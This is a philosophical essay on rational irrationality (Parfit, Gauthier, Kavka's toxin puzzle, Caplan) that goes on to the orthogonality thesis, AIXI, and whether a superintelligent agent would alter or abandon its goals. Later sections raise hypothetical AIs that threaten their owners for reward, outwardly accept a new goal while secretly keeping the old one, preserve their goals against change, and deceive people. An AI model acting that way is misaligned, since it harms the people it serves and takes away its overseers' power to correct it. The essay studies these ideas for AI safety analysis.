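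Taking the drug was rational because nothing else gave the family a better chance. What the father does under its influence is irrational, and he might hurt himself or the children, though he has no gun and the risk is much smaller than the one he escaped. Parfit calls this "rational irrationality" and uses it to argue against the principle that if it is rational to give oneself a motive, and would be irrational to get rid of it, then acting on that motive can't be irrational. The father's madness meets both conditions while the robber is in the house, because sobering up would put the children back in danger, but his acts are still irrational.

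David Gauthier objected that the crazy acts are useful because they convince the robber, so they are rational on anyone's view. Parfit (2001), in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, answers with a version of the story in which the robber sees the father drink the drug and already knows what it does, so the ravings do nothing more to convince him. The father beats his children because he loves them, and burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them.

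### Gauthier on dispositions

Gauthier thought that even acts like these could be rational. He wrote of the drugged father's insanity, in a remark Parfit quotes, that "the actions to which it gives rise are rational actions". On this view, a disposition is rational if having it makes a person's life go best, and an act is rational if it comes from such a disposition.

The view is more attractive when the disposition is trustworthiness. Gauthier's *Assure and Threaten* (1994) adapts a story of Hume's about two farmers. One farmer's crops will be ready next week and his neighbour's a week later, and both would do better harvesting together than alone. But the first farmer is about to sell up and retire to Florida, and doesn't care about his neighbour. Once his own crops are in, he will gain nothing from the work of returning the help. If he always does whatever is best for him from that moment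 on, he won't return it. The neighbour can see this and refuses to help, so each man harvests alone. A farmer who keeps his word would do better. Gauthier concludes that it is rational to keep it, even when the time comes to return the help.

Gauthier had already defended morality in this way in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). According to MacIntosh's *Two Gauthiers?*, the argument is that it is rational to become disposed to act morally towards people who have the same disposition, and then rational to act on it.

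Parfit replies that it can be rational to acquire a disposition that it is irrational to act on. He imagines two people on a desert island who can't hide their dispositions from each other. One always carries out his threats, and he enslaves the other by threatening to destroy the island with a bomb. The slave frees himself by becoming someone who ignores all threats, whatever the consequences, since there is no point in threatening such a person. Then the bomber forgets this and threatens to blow them both up unless he gets a coconut. The other man refuses, and they both die. Parfit thinks it was rational for the slave to become a threat-ignorer, because doing so was likely to free him, but irrational to die rather than give up a coconut.

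Gauthier at first accepted that it was. He later held that people needn't stick to a disposition once they know that acquiring it has made their lives worse. Parfit therefore adds to his example that the man would have died long ago without his disposition, and that a rescue party has just landed on the beach. Acquiring the disposition has clearly been good for him overall, so on Gauthier's revised view he should still keep the coconut and die.

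Gauthier could instead require that the disposition be good for the person when he acts. That gives the right answer about the coconut, but it gives an answer Gauthier would reject about the farmer, who would be better off without his trustworthiness once his crops are in. Parfit makes the same point about any promise that someone could break quickly and in secret.

Gauthier also argued that people who accept his theory of rationality do better than people who accept the usual one. Even if they do, that doesn't make the theory true. Gauthier himself imagined a demon who rewards people for having false beliefs about rationality. In Parfit's example, the demon rewards the belief that nobody acts rationally unless his name is Bertie and he is wearing a pink bow tie. This belief would still be false, even though it would be useful to hold.

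In *Assure and Threaten*, Gauthier gives a better answer. Beliefs aim at truth, which is separate from whether they are useful. He denies that actions have a comparable standard of their own. A person has an aim, such as having her life go as well as possible, and the rational way to deliberate is whichever way best serves that aim, counting both the opportunities that way of deliberating creates and the acts it recommends. This version needn't imply that it is rational for the father to burn his manuscripts, since no sensible way of deliberating recommends that. It does imply that it is rational to drink poison even after receiving the reward for intending to drink it.

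### The toxin puzzle

In *The Toxin Puzzle*, Kavka (1983) imagines that an eccentric billionaire shows you a vial of toxin that would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. He will pay you a million dollars tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink it tomorrow afternoon. The money will be in your account hours before you are due to drink the toxin, and you are free to change your mind and not drink it.

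Most people would put up with a day's illness for a million dollars, so merely intending to should be easy. Kavka thought that it might be impossible. Levy (2009), in *On the Rationalist Solution to Gregory Kavka’s Toxin Puzzle*, sets out his reasoning in steps, which come to this:

1. By tomorrow afternoon you will either have the money or not, and drinking the toxin can't change that.
2. So you will have no good reason to drink it, and the pain will be a substantial reason not to.
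3. You know all this tonight.
4. You can't intend to do what you believe you will have no good reason to do and a substantial reason not to do.
5. So you can't form the intention tonight, and you won't get the money.

The million dollars is a reason to *have* the intention, but intentions normally respond to reasons for doing the thing intended. *Reasons to Intend* draws a parallel with belief, for which the standard kind of reason is evidence. If the billionaire offered you a million dollars to believe that the earth is flat, you might badly want to believe it and still fail.

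Philosophers disagree about why step 4 holds, if it does. Some say that people can intend only what they think they will have reason to do. Others say that people can't intend what they don't believe they will even try to do, and a clear-sighted person expects not to try to drink the toxin. *So why can't you intend to drink the toxin?* argues that neither explanation is fundamental, and traces the problem to a constraint on forming intentions by deliberating. In a case of akrasia, a gambler can intend to go to the casino while judging that he shouldn't, because something about gambling attracts him. Nothing about a day of sickness attracts anyone to the toxin once the money is settled, so akrasia is not a clear counterexample to step 4.

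One solution is to stop seeing your situation clearly. Somers (2010), in *Kavka's toxin puzzle*, suggests making yourself forget that you can back out, or convincing yourself that the billionaire is lying and will force you to drink. These tricks serve the same purpose as the father's drug. A reader of the post suggests signing a contract to give a million dollars to a charity you dislike if you don't drink. That would give you an excellent reason to drink, but the puzzle rules out outside incentives.

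You could instead promise yourself that you will drink, but Levy doubts that this helps. A promise made to get rich creates at most a practical obligation, which is meant to serve your long-term interests. By tomorrow afternoon the money will be in the bank, so you will serve those interests better by breaking the promise.

Gauthier thinks that you can form the intention because it really would be rational to drink the toxin. Three things might happen:

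| Tonight | Tomorrow afternoon | Result |
|---|---|---|
| You intend to drink | You drink | $1 million and a day's illness |
| You intend to drink | You change your mind | $1 million |
| You don't intend to drink | You don't drink | Nothing |

The second row is the best, but you can't plan it, because if you plan to change your mind, you don't intend to drink in the first place. The first row is therefore the best plan available. When the afternoon comes, Gauthier says, you should ask whether carrying out the plan leaves you better off than if you had never made it. It does, because you gain a million dollars for a day's illness, so you should drink.

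He adds that nearly everyone would agree to spend a night strapped to a couch, with a time lock set to release the toxin into their mouths, if that were the only way to convince the billionaire. Deciding to drink would be less trouble. His opponents can agree that it would be less trouble for anyone who could do it, and still think it irrational to drink the toxin.

Levy grants that intending to drink and then drinking is better than doing neither, but it doesn't follow that every part of that course is rational. Gauthier judges the course by comparing its result with that of the alternative. If we compare drinking with not drinking in the same way, drinking is the worse choice, since it causes a day of pain and gains nothing. Levy finds no argument in Gauthier for judging the course and the drinking differently.

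Gauthier's main objection to the usual view is that it makes rationality a handicap, since a rational person would have to get around her own rationality to win the money. His own view has the same consequence, as he admits. Suppose a woman could save herself from serious misfortune by making an "apocalyptic" threat, which would be utterly disastrous for her to carry out. If the threat failed, carrying it out would leave her far worse off than if she had never made it, so by Gauthier's test it would be irrational. Knowing this, she can't sincerely make the threat, even though it would probably work. If rational people will sometimes lose out on any theory, the lost million is a weak reason to call drinking the toxin rational. It seems better to accept that a clear-sighted person can't win the money, and that she would have good reason to make herself less clear-sighted if she could.

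### Comfortable beliefs

The economist Bryan Caplan uses "rational irrationality" for something much more common. His theory, published in 2001 and developed in *The Myth of the Rational Voter*, is about people who reason carelessly because they enjoy a belief and would lose little by being wrong. Their carelessness is a fault in how they form beliefs, but it can serve their ends. Caplan treats this carelessness like anything else people want, and holds that they indulge in it more when they have less to lose by being wrong.

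Voting makes it very cheap. Suppose that a man likes to believe that a tariff on foreign goods would make his country richer. He is wrong, and the tariff would cost him $5,000. If his vote has a one in ten million chance of deciding the election, the expected cost to him of voting on his mistake is:

> 1/10,000,000 × $5,000 = $0.0005

That is a twentieth of a cent. If the belief gives him as much pleasure as a $5 sandwich, the pleasure is worth ten thousand times what the mistake is likely to cost him. But he would have a strong incentive to check the belief if he were about to put $5,000 of his savings into a company that would fail unless he was right.

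When most voters are in his position, the tariff passes and each of them loses $5,000 for $5 worth of comfort. None of them could have prevented this by thinking harder alone. The older theory of "rational ignorance" is only that voters don't bother to inform themselves. Ignorant voters might err in all directions, so their mistakes could cancel out and leave the decision to the well informed. Caplan's theory works only if voters' mistakes lean the same way. The philosopher Michael Huemer, who accepts the theory, suggests they might because people like beliefs that favour their own group, suit their self-image, please their friends or fit what they already think.

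The voter can't be fully aware of what he is doing. If he worked out the sum above and kept the belief for the sake of the $5, he would have to suspect that it was false, which would spoil the comfort. Parfit makes a similar point about a dying man who pays a hypnotist to convince him that he is healthy. The hypnotist must also make him forget the visit. Caplan thinks that voters relax their standards and accept bad arguments, much as people do on Mele's account of self-deception, rather than deliberately believing what they know to be false. A voter could probably admit that he is careless about politics in general, as long as he didn't ask which of his opinions were worse as a result.

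This makes it doubtful that "rational" is the right word for the voter. The father saw his danger and chose the drug, but the voter never chose to be careless. At most, he is more careless when it harms him less, as he would be if he had chosen it. That may be enough for an economist to predict how he will vote, but it doesn't show that he has reasoned well about anything.

The calculation also leaves out the cost to everyone else. If the tariff would cost each of 100 million people $5,000, the total loss is $500 billion, and a one in ten million chance of causing it has an expected cost of $50,000. A voter who cared about a stranger's loss even a thousandth as much as his own would count that as $50, ten times what his comfort is worth. So the comfort is worth the mistake only to someone who is almost entirely selfish, or who has never thought about the stakes this way. I suspect that most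 voters are the second kind, and if so their carelessness doesn't serve their own ends very well.

Other critics, Geoffrey Brennan and Loren Lomasky, explain the same votes differently. They think people vote to express themselves, much as fans cheer for a team. A fan can cheer without believing his team will win, and on this view a man can vote for the tariff to show loyalty to local workers without having any biased belief about its effects. Asking voters to bet their own money might help separate the theories, since Caplan would expect their opinions to shift and Brennan and Lomasky would not have to. The economist Donald Wittman objects more fundamentally that democracies work well, which would leave Caplan with much less to explain.

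### Acquiring a bad end

The father's drug damages his ability to pursue his ends, but a different drug could have saved the family by giving him a new end, such as keeping the safe shut, and making him care about nothing else. Threats to his children would again be useless. He might pursue this end with great skill, hiding the key and misleading the robber about the combination. It would have been rational for him to acquire this end, even though it would be as mad as Ahab's.

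This isn't puzzling on a value-based theory. The good effects of caring about the safe are reasons to take the drug, just as the million dollars is a reason to have an intention, but they don't make a shut safe worth more than a child. The simplest desire-based theory implies, more strangely, that once the drug takes effect, the father has most reason to keep the safe shut, even if his children die as a result, because that is his strongest desire. Sobel's version, which also counts later reasons, can soften this result if the drug wears off and the father again wants his children to live.

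In a more ordinary example from Parfit, Kate is a writer whose strongest desire is that her books be as good as possible. She often works until she is exhausted and depressed. She believes that only the quality of her experiences matters to her well-being, and that it is irrational to do what is worse for oneself, so she thinks she is acting irrationally when she works this hard. But if she cared less about her books, her work would bore her and her life would be worse on the whole. She concludes that her acts are irrational but that she isn't, because it would be irrational to lose the desire behind them.

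Kate says that she could stop work earlier while keeping the desire, but that she would do so reliably only if she cared less. Parfit allows that if she could sometimes stop by an effort of will, she is irrational in a weak sense. Her case is easier to accept than the father's, partly because good books seem worth caring about. Someone who believes they are may doubt that her late nights are irrational, and think the mistake lies in her theory of well-being instead.

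Kate can keep checking whether her desire is good for her, because she still cares about her own well-being. The father can't keep checking whether his new end is good for his children once he has taken the new drug. If the drug never wore off, he would see no point in taking an antidote after the robber had gone, unless it helped him guard the safe. Any agent that chooses a new end, including an artificial one that can change its own goals, has to choose by the ends it has at the time, and may lose those ends by doing so.

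## Can any level of intelligence be combined with any final goal?

According to the orthogonality thesis, an agent of almost any intelligence could have almost any final goal. Bostrom (2012) named the thesis in *The Superintelligent Will*. He pictures intelligence and final goals as orthogonal, or perpendicular, axes of a graph. Nearly every point on the graph stands for a possible agent, so some possible agents are extremely intelligent and have absurd goals. An artificial mind might also lack the competing concerns of a human like Ahab, who wants the whale far more than anything else but still eats, sleeps and sometimes thinks of his wife.

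The standard example is the paperclip maximiser, an artificial intelligence (AI) whose only final goal is to maximise the number of paperclips. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) traces it to a paper Bostrom published in 2003. Such an AI might study physics, build factories or be kind to its owners, but only to get more paperclips. Making it more intelligent would make it better at producing paperclips without making it any less interested in them.

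Bostrom thinks a highly intelligent mind with a bizarre final goal seems strange because we are used to human minds, which are all much alike. The philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill seem very different to us, but they are very similar compared with the full range of possible minds. Even an intelligent alien would presumably have evolved, so it might care about food, injury or its young, but an AI need not have any of these concerns as a final goal.

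### What Bostrom means by intelligence

Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning in general. He avoids the word "rationality" because some philosophers think that being rational includes having sensible ends. He therefore uses the example of Parfit's Tuesday hedonist, who may be irrational but could still be excellent at predicting and planning.

The definition rules out calling an agent unintelligent just because its goal is silly, but it doesn't by itself make the thesis true. Perhaps no mind could become very good at planning without also coming to care about, say, knowledge or other minds.

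The *Orthogonality Thesis* article on Arbital, a website that explains ideas about AI, argues that adopting a richer definition of intelligence, one that excludes a paperclip maximiser, wouldn't change what the machine could do. If it could surround the sun with solar collectors to power its factories, people would have the same reason to worry about it whatever they called it.

### If Hume was wrong about motivation

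One objection to the thesis is that a sufficiently intelligent agent would discover what is good, and that believing something to be good would make the agent pursue it. This objection fails if Hume was right that beliefs alone can't move anyone to act. Bostrom welcomes this support but describes three ways the thesis could be true even if Hume was wrong.

First, the agent's other desires might be stronger. Perhaps Ahab's recognition that his goal is mad gives him some motive to turn back, but his hatred of the whale overwhelms it. Second, a highly intelligent agent might never acquire the beliefs that motivate by themselves. It could know a great deal about metals and markets without forming any view about what is good. Third, it might be possible to build a system in which nothing works like a human belief or desire. If it could still search for effective plans, its builders might be able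 to direct that search toward any goal.

These are only possibilities, but they are enough to show that the thesis doesn't depend on Hume. Bostrom makes a similar reply to people who believe in moral facts that motivate anyone who fully understands them. He says a brilliant planner might lack the ability to understand such facts fully.

### Exceptions

Bostrom qualifies the thesis with the words "more or less", which allow for exceptions. A very simple system may not have enough memory to hold a complicated goal, or enough processing power for the goal to affect its decisions. And a mind that can change itself may not stay intelligent for long if it urgently wants to be stupid.

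In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong says that the thesis is false if taken literally. Some goals refer directly or indirectly to the agent's own intelligence, such as the goal of impressing people who want the agent to be less efficient. Others are too unwieldy. An agent can't function if describing its goal takes five planets' worth of material, or if checking the goal takes twenty years each time. Armstrong therefore defends a narrower thesis, that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any final goal that is of manageable complexity and does not refer to their intelligence.

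He doesn't exclude impossible goals. An agent could set out to disprove a basic rule of logic, and it would soon realize that this required showing logic to be inconsistent, which mathematicians have occasionally attempted. Other goals are achievable, but no agent, however intelligent, would know how to plan for them. One example on Arbital is an agent that wants a certain scrambled code, computed from the exact state of the universe, to equal zero as often as possible.

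### Wanting paperclips

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on AI safety, argues for the thesis by comparing an agent paid to make paperclips with one that simply wants them. In the version on Arbital, aliens offer us a million dollars' worth of new wealth for every paperclip we make. We would have no special intellectual difficulty working out how many paperclips each plan would produce and looking for one that would produce a lot. We would also keep eating, because we couldn't make paperclips if we starved.

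The answers to those questions do not depend on who asks them or why. An agent that wanted paperclips for their own sake could therefore ask the same questions and find the same plans as we would. The work of choosing means would be the same, even though paperclips would be a final end for the agent and only a proximate end for us.

Arbital argues that an agent that wants only paperclips wouldn't fall behind for lack of curiosity. If we can see that studying electromagnetism would lead to more paperclips, an equally intelligent agent can see it too, and it doesn't need to enjoy science to study it.

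This is a good answer for an agent that already knows a lot, but it is less clear how the agent would come to know that much. Children explore long before they can work out why exploring is useful, and a mind that investigated only what it already saw a use for might learn much more slowly. A designer could build in curiosity from the start, but the agent might then come to care about more than paperclips.

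Arbital also says the comparison could fail if a mind could go on wanting paperclips for their own sake only because of a defect that kept it from noticing how pointless they are and also made it worse at planning. People working for the aliens would have no such defect, since they would know why they were making paperclips. The argument works only if a mind can reflect clearly on a pointless final goal and still keep it.

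### AIXI

The argument from paperclips relies on what we find easy to imagine. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter's AIXI, by contrast, is an agent with an exact mathematical definition, so we can inspect the definition to see where the goal comes in. In *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Hutter (2012) explains that AIXI and its environment take turns. AIXI acts, and the environment sends back an observation, such as a camera image, and a numerical reward. In chess, the reward might be 1 for winning, −1 for losing and 0 the rest of the time. AIXI tries to maximize its total reward over its lifetime.

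It doesn't know what kind of environment it is in, so it considers every computer program that might be producing what it sees. To choose an action, it does the following:

1. It discards every program that conflicts with what has happened so far.
2. It gives each remaining program a weight of 2<sup>−ℓ</sup>, where ℓ is the program's length in bits. Each extra bit halves the weight, so simple explanations count for more.
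3. For each action it could take now, it works out the total future reward it would get under each program, assuming that it will also choose as well as it can in every later round.
4. It averages those totals using the weights, and takes the action with the highest average.

Suppose that only two programs are left, one 3 bits long and the other 5. Their weights are 1/8 and 1/32, so the shorter one gets 80% of the total weight and the longer one 20%. AIXI can pull a left or a right lever. According to the shorter program, the left lever always pays 1 and the right lever pays nothing. According to the longer one, the left lever pays nothing and the right lever always pays 10. Looking only one round ahead, the averages are:

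> Left: 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8
>
> Right: 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 10 = 2

AIXI pulls the right lever. If it gets nothing, it discards the longer program and pulls the left lever from then on.

This procedure stays the same whatever the reward is for. Armstrong points out that one can attach a reward to any measurable goal, so the same agent would work equally hard at curing malaria or making paperclips. Hutter reports that a practical approximation of AIXI learned noughts and crosses, Pac-Man and a simple form of poker by trial and error, without being given the rules.

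Armstrong calls AIXI the theoretically best agent of its kind, which is true only on average. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains that no other agent can expect more reward across all computable environments when simpler ones count for more, but others may do better in a particular environment. AIXI can also start with bad assumptions. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes a version that begins almost certain that it will never receive reward again if it departs from some arbitrary routine. It may then follow the routine forever and never find out that it was wrong. This weakness could affect AIXI whatever its reward was for, so it doesn't count against the thesis.

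More importantly, nobody could ever run AIXI, because it would have to consider infinitely many programs. A computer could produce a series of guesses at AIXI's next action that eventually settled on the right one, but there might never be a way to tell that they had settled.

The other limitation is that AIXI's only final goal is reward. If its owners reward it for making paperclips, paperclips are just a proximate end, and AIXI may get more reward by threatening its owners than by making them. So the original AIXI strictly shows only that one final goal can go with many proximate ones. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) largely fix this by replacing the reward with a utility function that scores the agent's whole history of actions and observations. They prove that a best way of acting exists for every such function that is *continuous*,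 which roughly means that events in the very distant future make little difference to the score.

They also give an example of a goal without this property. An agent may press a button once, and if it presses in round t, it gets 1 − 1/t. Pressing in round 2 gives it 0.5, in round 10 it gives 0.9, and in round 1,000 it gives 0.999. Pressing one round later would always give it more, but an agent that never presses gets nothing. No agent can pursue this goal perfectly, though a sensible one would wait for a long time and then press.

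Even this more general AIXI has preferences only about its own actions and observations. If fake paperclips looked exactly like real ones in every observation it made, it couldn't prefer the real ones. The Arbital article says that a time-limited version of AIXI would similarly be hard to redesign to care about creating diamonds in the outside world, but replies that the thesis is about all possible designs, so the failure of one doesn't refute it. That is correct, but it also means that AIXI is better evidence about goals like winning at Pac-Man than about goals like filling the world with paperclips.

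### What a denial would require

Armstrong tries to extend the argument from impossible agents like AIXI to ones that could exist. Let G be any goal that his narrower thesis covers, and imagine a super-agent with unlimited computing power that wants G. It tries to design the best agent for achieving G that could exist in our world. If it can succeed, then a highly intelligent agent with goal G is possible, even though the super-agent itself is not.

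Anyone who denies the thesis must therefore say that for some goal G the super-agent would fail. Armstrong lists other things that they would have to accept:

- A human society with huge resources and a million years to work on the problem could not design an efficient agent with goal G, however badly it wanted to.
- A well-resourced human society that was highly motivated to achieve G could not do so itself, and neither could any alien society.
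- No course of rewards could train a highly efficient agent to pursue G.
- No evolutionary pressure could produce one.

He finds these claims extraordinarily strong. But the list is a weaker objection than its length suggests, because he says the later claims all follow from the first, which is that no efficient agent with goal G can exist. Someone with a good argument for that claim could accept them all.

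The fact that people would make paperclips with great skill if somebody threatened to kill them otherwise does not seem to show that any level of intelligence can be combined with any final goal, because their final goal would be to stay alive. An opponent can admit that a frightened society would be good at making paperclips and still deny that a highly intelligent mind could want them for their own sake.

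Armstrong answers this in a discussion of what people could build. He describes a single machine with two parts, which play the roles of the person making the threat and the person under threat. The first part, which needn't be very clever, measures progress towards G and punishes the second when there isn't enough. The second part does the thinking. Armstrong says informally that an agent has a goal if it reaches similar outcomes from very different starting positions, and by this test the whole machine has goal G. One may doubt that it wants G for its own sake, but it will pursue G skilfully and persistently, and that is what matters to anyone whose interests conflict with G.

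Armstrong distinguishes two ways the thesis might fail for AIs that people could actually build. Under what he calls convergence, every superintelligence that people designed (an AI far more intelligent than they are) would end up with one of a small set of goals. Under what he calls incompleteness, there would be large categories of goals that no such AI could have.

Armstrong thinks convergence is very unlikely, since designers would do everything they could to prevent it if they suspected it. He also argues that it would make an "Oracle" impossible, meaning a superintelligent AI that accurately answers questions about the world. With an Oracle, a less intelligent AI with goal G could ask what each available action would lead to and choose the one that served G best. The two together would amount to a superintelligence with goal G. Armstrong admits that his arguments are weaker against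 incompleteness, and that they don't prove the thesis for AIs people could build.

### Three different claims

People use the name "orthogonality thesis" for at least three claims:

- **Possibility.** Highly intelligent agents with almost any final goal could exist.
- **No extra difficulty.** Such an agent need be no more complicated or inefficient than its goal requires.
- **No correlation.** Among the intelligent agents that actually come to exist, intelligence has nothing to do with how good their goals are.

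Arbital calls the first claim the weak form of the thesis and the second the strong form. Bostrom states the weak form. He says in a footnote that nearly any combination is *logically* possible, and that giving a superintelligence a particular goal may not be easy in practice.

The word "orthogonal" makes it easy to assume the third claim, because statisticians often use it to mean "uncorrelated". Armstrong's statement that high intelligence puts "extremely little constraint" on an agent's final goals is also ambiguous. It could mean that few combinations of intelligence and goals are impossible, or that all are about equally likely. The first can be true without the second. A milk bottle can hold almost any liquid, but nearly all milk bottles contain milk because the people who fill them want milk.

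The arguments support different claims:

| Argument | What it supports |
|---|---|
| There are vastly many possible minds | Possibility, but only weakly |
| We could plan just as well if aliens paid us for paperclips | Possibility, and no extra difficulty if wanting paperclips for their own sake costs no skill |
| AIXI works for any reward | Possibility, given unlimited computing power |
| A super-agent could design a real agent with goal G | Possibility in our world |
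| An Oracle could advise an AI with goal G | That people could build such agents, if they could build an Oracle |

The first argument in the table is that if a mind's design takes a million bits to describe, there are 2<sup>1,000,000</sup> designs, and it would be surprising if none of them wanted paperclips. But by the same reasoning, some of them believe that 2 + 2 = 5, and we don't expect those to be good engineers. Arbital accepts this and says that the other arguments are better because they don't apply equally to false beliefs. A mind that makes arithmetic errors will make bad predictions about bridges, but one that prefers paperclips to people need not make any bad predictions.

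The evidence for the second claim is weaker than for the first. In the comments on Arbital's article, the AI researcher Paul Christiano says that the only robust argument he sees concerns agents with unlimited computing power and has no bearing on efficiency. He thinks it very likely that an agent with any given goal could be at least half as efficient as the best agents, but he objects to being 99% sure of it.

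He also worries that a powerful mind may contain many internal processes, some of which tend to spread and displace the rest. A mind with a fixed goal would have to keep restraining them, while a mind that only wanted to expand could let them compete. He thinks human values are more likely than paperclips to put a mind at a disadvantage in this way. The disadvantage might not matter much. In his example, two projects race to take over the world, and their productivity varies randomly by about a factor of two. A project with a 5% handicap would still win about 48% of the time.

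None of the five arguments supports the third claim. Even if nearly any goal is possible and very few possible goals are good for people, it doesn't follow that a superintelligence is almost certain to have a bad one. It would follow if somebody picked the goal at random, but developers try to choose goals they like. They may fail, but we can't infer how often from the possibility claim, because that depends on how they build and train AI systems.

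Bostrom himself suggests that there is a correlation. He writes that it would be easier to build an AI with a simple goal, like maximising paperclips, than one with human-like values. If so, we should expect simple goals to be more common among AIs than they would be by chance. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) gives a different reason to expect a correlation, describing the intelligence of evolved creatures as closely tied to what they need to survive.

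The possibility claim is still useful against anyone who thinks that a sufficiently intelligent AI is bound to be good. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* makes this modest use of the thesis, saying that high capability doesn't guarantee that an AI will have any particular final goal. Armstrong, too, says that the thesis matters to AI designers mainly as a warning that they must work carefully on an AI's goals.

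### The gun and the scanner

Having a goal is one thing and keeping it is another. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function*, describe cases in which an intelligent agent would choose to give up its final goal. ("AGI" stands for artificial general intelligence, an AI that can handle a wide range of tasks.)

An agent can sometimes best serve its final goal by giving that goal up. In the clearest case, a villain points a gun at a paperclip maximiser and says he has a scanner that reads utility functions. Unless the agent adopts the utility function he specifies, he will shoot it and then destroy everything it values. If it refuses, it will make no more paperclips and he will destroy the existing ones, whereas agreeing would at least save those.

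An agent rarely has a reason to change its final goals, because it can usually do whatever a new utility function would recommend while secretly keeping the old one. But here the villain can see the utility function itself, so pretending won't work. The agent is in the same position as the father who takes a drug that makes him care only about keeping the safe shut.

Miller and colleagues think that less dramatic cases could be common where other agents are powerful and can at least partly see what an agent wants. An AI might make itself hate breaking promises so that others will trust it. Such changes can go badly wrong, as in their example of a paperclip maximiser and a thumbtack maximiser that form an alliance and each change their utility function to value both objects equally. A stronger AI that loves thumbtacks and detests paperclips then threatens war unless they adopt its values.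 They agree, because the three of them together will make so many thumbtacks that even a universe without paperclips scores well on their current utility function. The original paperclip maximiser has made two voluntary changes, each an improvement by its values at the time, and now wants to get rid of paperclips. It could have protected itself by including in the first change a refusal to accept any later one that was bad for paperclips.

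Fierce competition might push agents to give up more of their original goals. Suppose that many AIs are struggling to survive, and that an AI gets more help from others the more its utility function favours treating allies well. Let p be the share of its utility function devoted to influencing others this way. An AI with a slightly lower p than its neighbours gets fewer resources and dies, so p rises towards 1 and little remains of anyone's original goal. The AIs might all end up with nearly the same utility function. Miller and colleagues stress that this is only a possibility, since the AIs might agree to limit p, and sharing some values would make agreement easier.

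The cases refute what Miller and colleagues call the strong orthogonality thesis, that almost any goal and level of intelligence are compatible in *any* environment. (Arbital's strong form is a different claim, about difficulty.) They do not refute the weak thesis, that the two are compatible in *some* environment. When the villain arrives, the agent is already highly intelligent and wants paperclips, which is all the possibility claim requires.

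The cases may fit more naturally as exceptions to goal-content integrity, an agent's tendency to preserve its present final goals because keeping them makes them more likely to be achieved. Bostrom had already allowed such exceptions, for example when an agent adopts the final goal of keeping its commitments so that others will make deals with it. Miller and colleagues accept that most of their cases can be described either way, but they prefer to call them counterexamples to the strong thesis because whether the agent changes its goal usually depends on how intelligent it is.

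In a report that the journal published, one referee of *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function* doubted that agents would need to change their goals so often. Under "updateless" decision theory, an agent follows the policy it would have wanted to commit to in advance. Such an agent can keep a promise it would gain by breaking, without coming to value promises, much as Gauthier thought a rational farmer could. This answers some of the cases about promises and threats, but apparently not the scanner case, because the villain there demands a new goal and not just new behaviour. Another referee accepted that the scanner case seemed to work but doubted that it generalised.

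An agent far more powerful than any other around it would not have to worry about the villain or the competition. Miller and colleagues think it would probably keep its goal, since it would have no need to please or frighten anyone.

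## Would a fully rational agent abandon a bad goal?

Someone who threatens a paperclip maximiser with a gun can give it a reason to change its final goal, but that reason has nothing to do with whether paperclips are worth making. Some philosophers think that a sufficiently intelligent agent would abandon the goal without being threatened, because it would see that paperclips don't matter more than people.

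If being fully rational includes having sensible ends, then a fully rational agent would by definition give up a bad goal. It is harder to say whether an agent that is extremely good at prediction and planning would also have sensible ends.

### The argument from moral realism

Moral realism is the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. The philosopher Leonard Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, examines an argument that starts from this view. He takes it from the mathematician Olle Häggström, who is himself sceptical of moral realism. It runs as follows:

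1. There are moral facts.
2. A sufficiently intelligent agent would discover them.
3. An agent that judges that it morally ought to do something is motivated to do it.
4. So a sufficiently intelligent agent would be motivated to act morally.

Suppose a paperclip maximiser is about to dismantle a hospital for the steel in its beds. If the argument is sound, a sufficiently intelligent one would realise that it ought to leave the hospital alone, and would have a motive to do so. (The motive might still be weaker than its desire for steel, so the argument needs a further assumption to show that the machine would stop.)

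Anyone who agrees with Street will reject the argument at the start. On her view, an agent's reasons follow from its own values and the facts, so a consistent paperclip maximiser makes no mistake. Most metaethicists, the philosophers who study the nature of morality, disagree with her. Dung cites a 2020 survey in which 65% of them accepted or leaned towards moral realism and 41% accepted or leaned towards *internalism*, the view that moral judgements motivate. If the two opinions were unrelated, about 0.65 × 0.41 = 27% would hold both. Dung thinks realists are more likely than others to reject internalism, so the true figure is probably lower.

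An agent intelligent enough to take over the world would surely know calculus and know that no bachelor is married. Neither can be directly observed, so a moral realist may ask why moral facts should be harder to discover. But false mathematical beliefs tend to lead to contradictions or practical failures, such as collapsing bridges, while Street's ideally coherent Caligula faces neither problem. If intelligence improves beliefs mainly by making them consistent and checking them against observation, a highly intelligent agent that started with a terrible moral view might end up with a more refined version of it.

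The realist can answer that reflection sometimes does more than remove inconsistencies. Someone who has been in agony can see that agony is bad without inferring it from anything else. That may be true of people, but an AI that had never felt pain would lack this evidence and might have to rely on human testimony.

Defenders of the orthogonality thesis can accept that a highly intelligent machine would understand morality. A paperclip maximiser that wanted to deceive people would need to know a great deal about their moral views. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson finds it odd that such a machine would master moral philosophy and never use it to question its own goal, though he accepts that this is possible. The philosopher Peter Railton suggests that learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to morally relevant features of a situation depend on each other, and points to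 cognitive deficits in psychopaths. If he is right, it may be hard to build a very intelligent machine that has no moral understanding. Dung replies that even a superintelligence that wrote the best ethics papers in the world might still want only paperclips.

The argument depends mostly on whether moral judgements motivate. Many internalists claim only that moral judgements motivate people who are psychologically normal, or practically rational, and an AI might be neither. But Dung grants the stronger claim that moral judgements motivate every possible agent, and argues that even this doesn't make a superintelligence safe.

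Dung considers amoralists, people who understand moral theory very well but don't care about it, such as a professor of moral philosophy who gives excellent advice and feels no inclination to follow it. Strong internalists usually don't deny that she could exist, only that she sincerely judges that she ought to do what she recommends. Perhaps when she calls lying wrong, she means only that other people call it wrong. Internalism is therefore a claim about what counts as a moral judgement, not a prediction about what clever agents will do. If a superintelligence announced that killing is wrong and then turned everyone into paperclips, a strong internalist would conclude that it hadn't made a genuine moral judgement, which Dung says is "not comforting."

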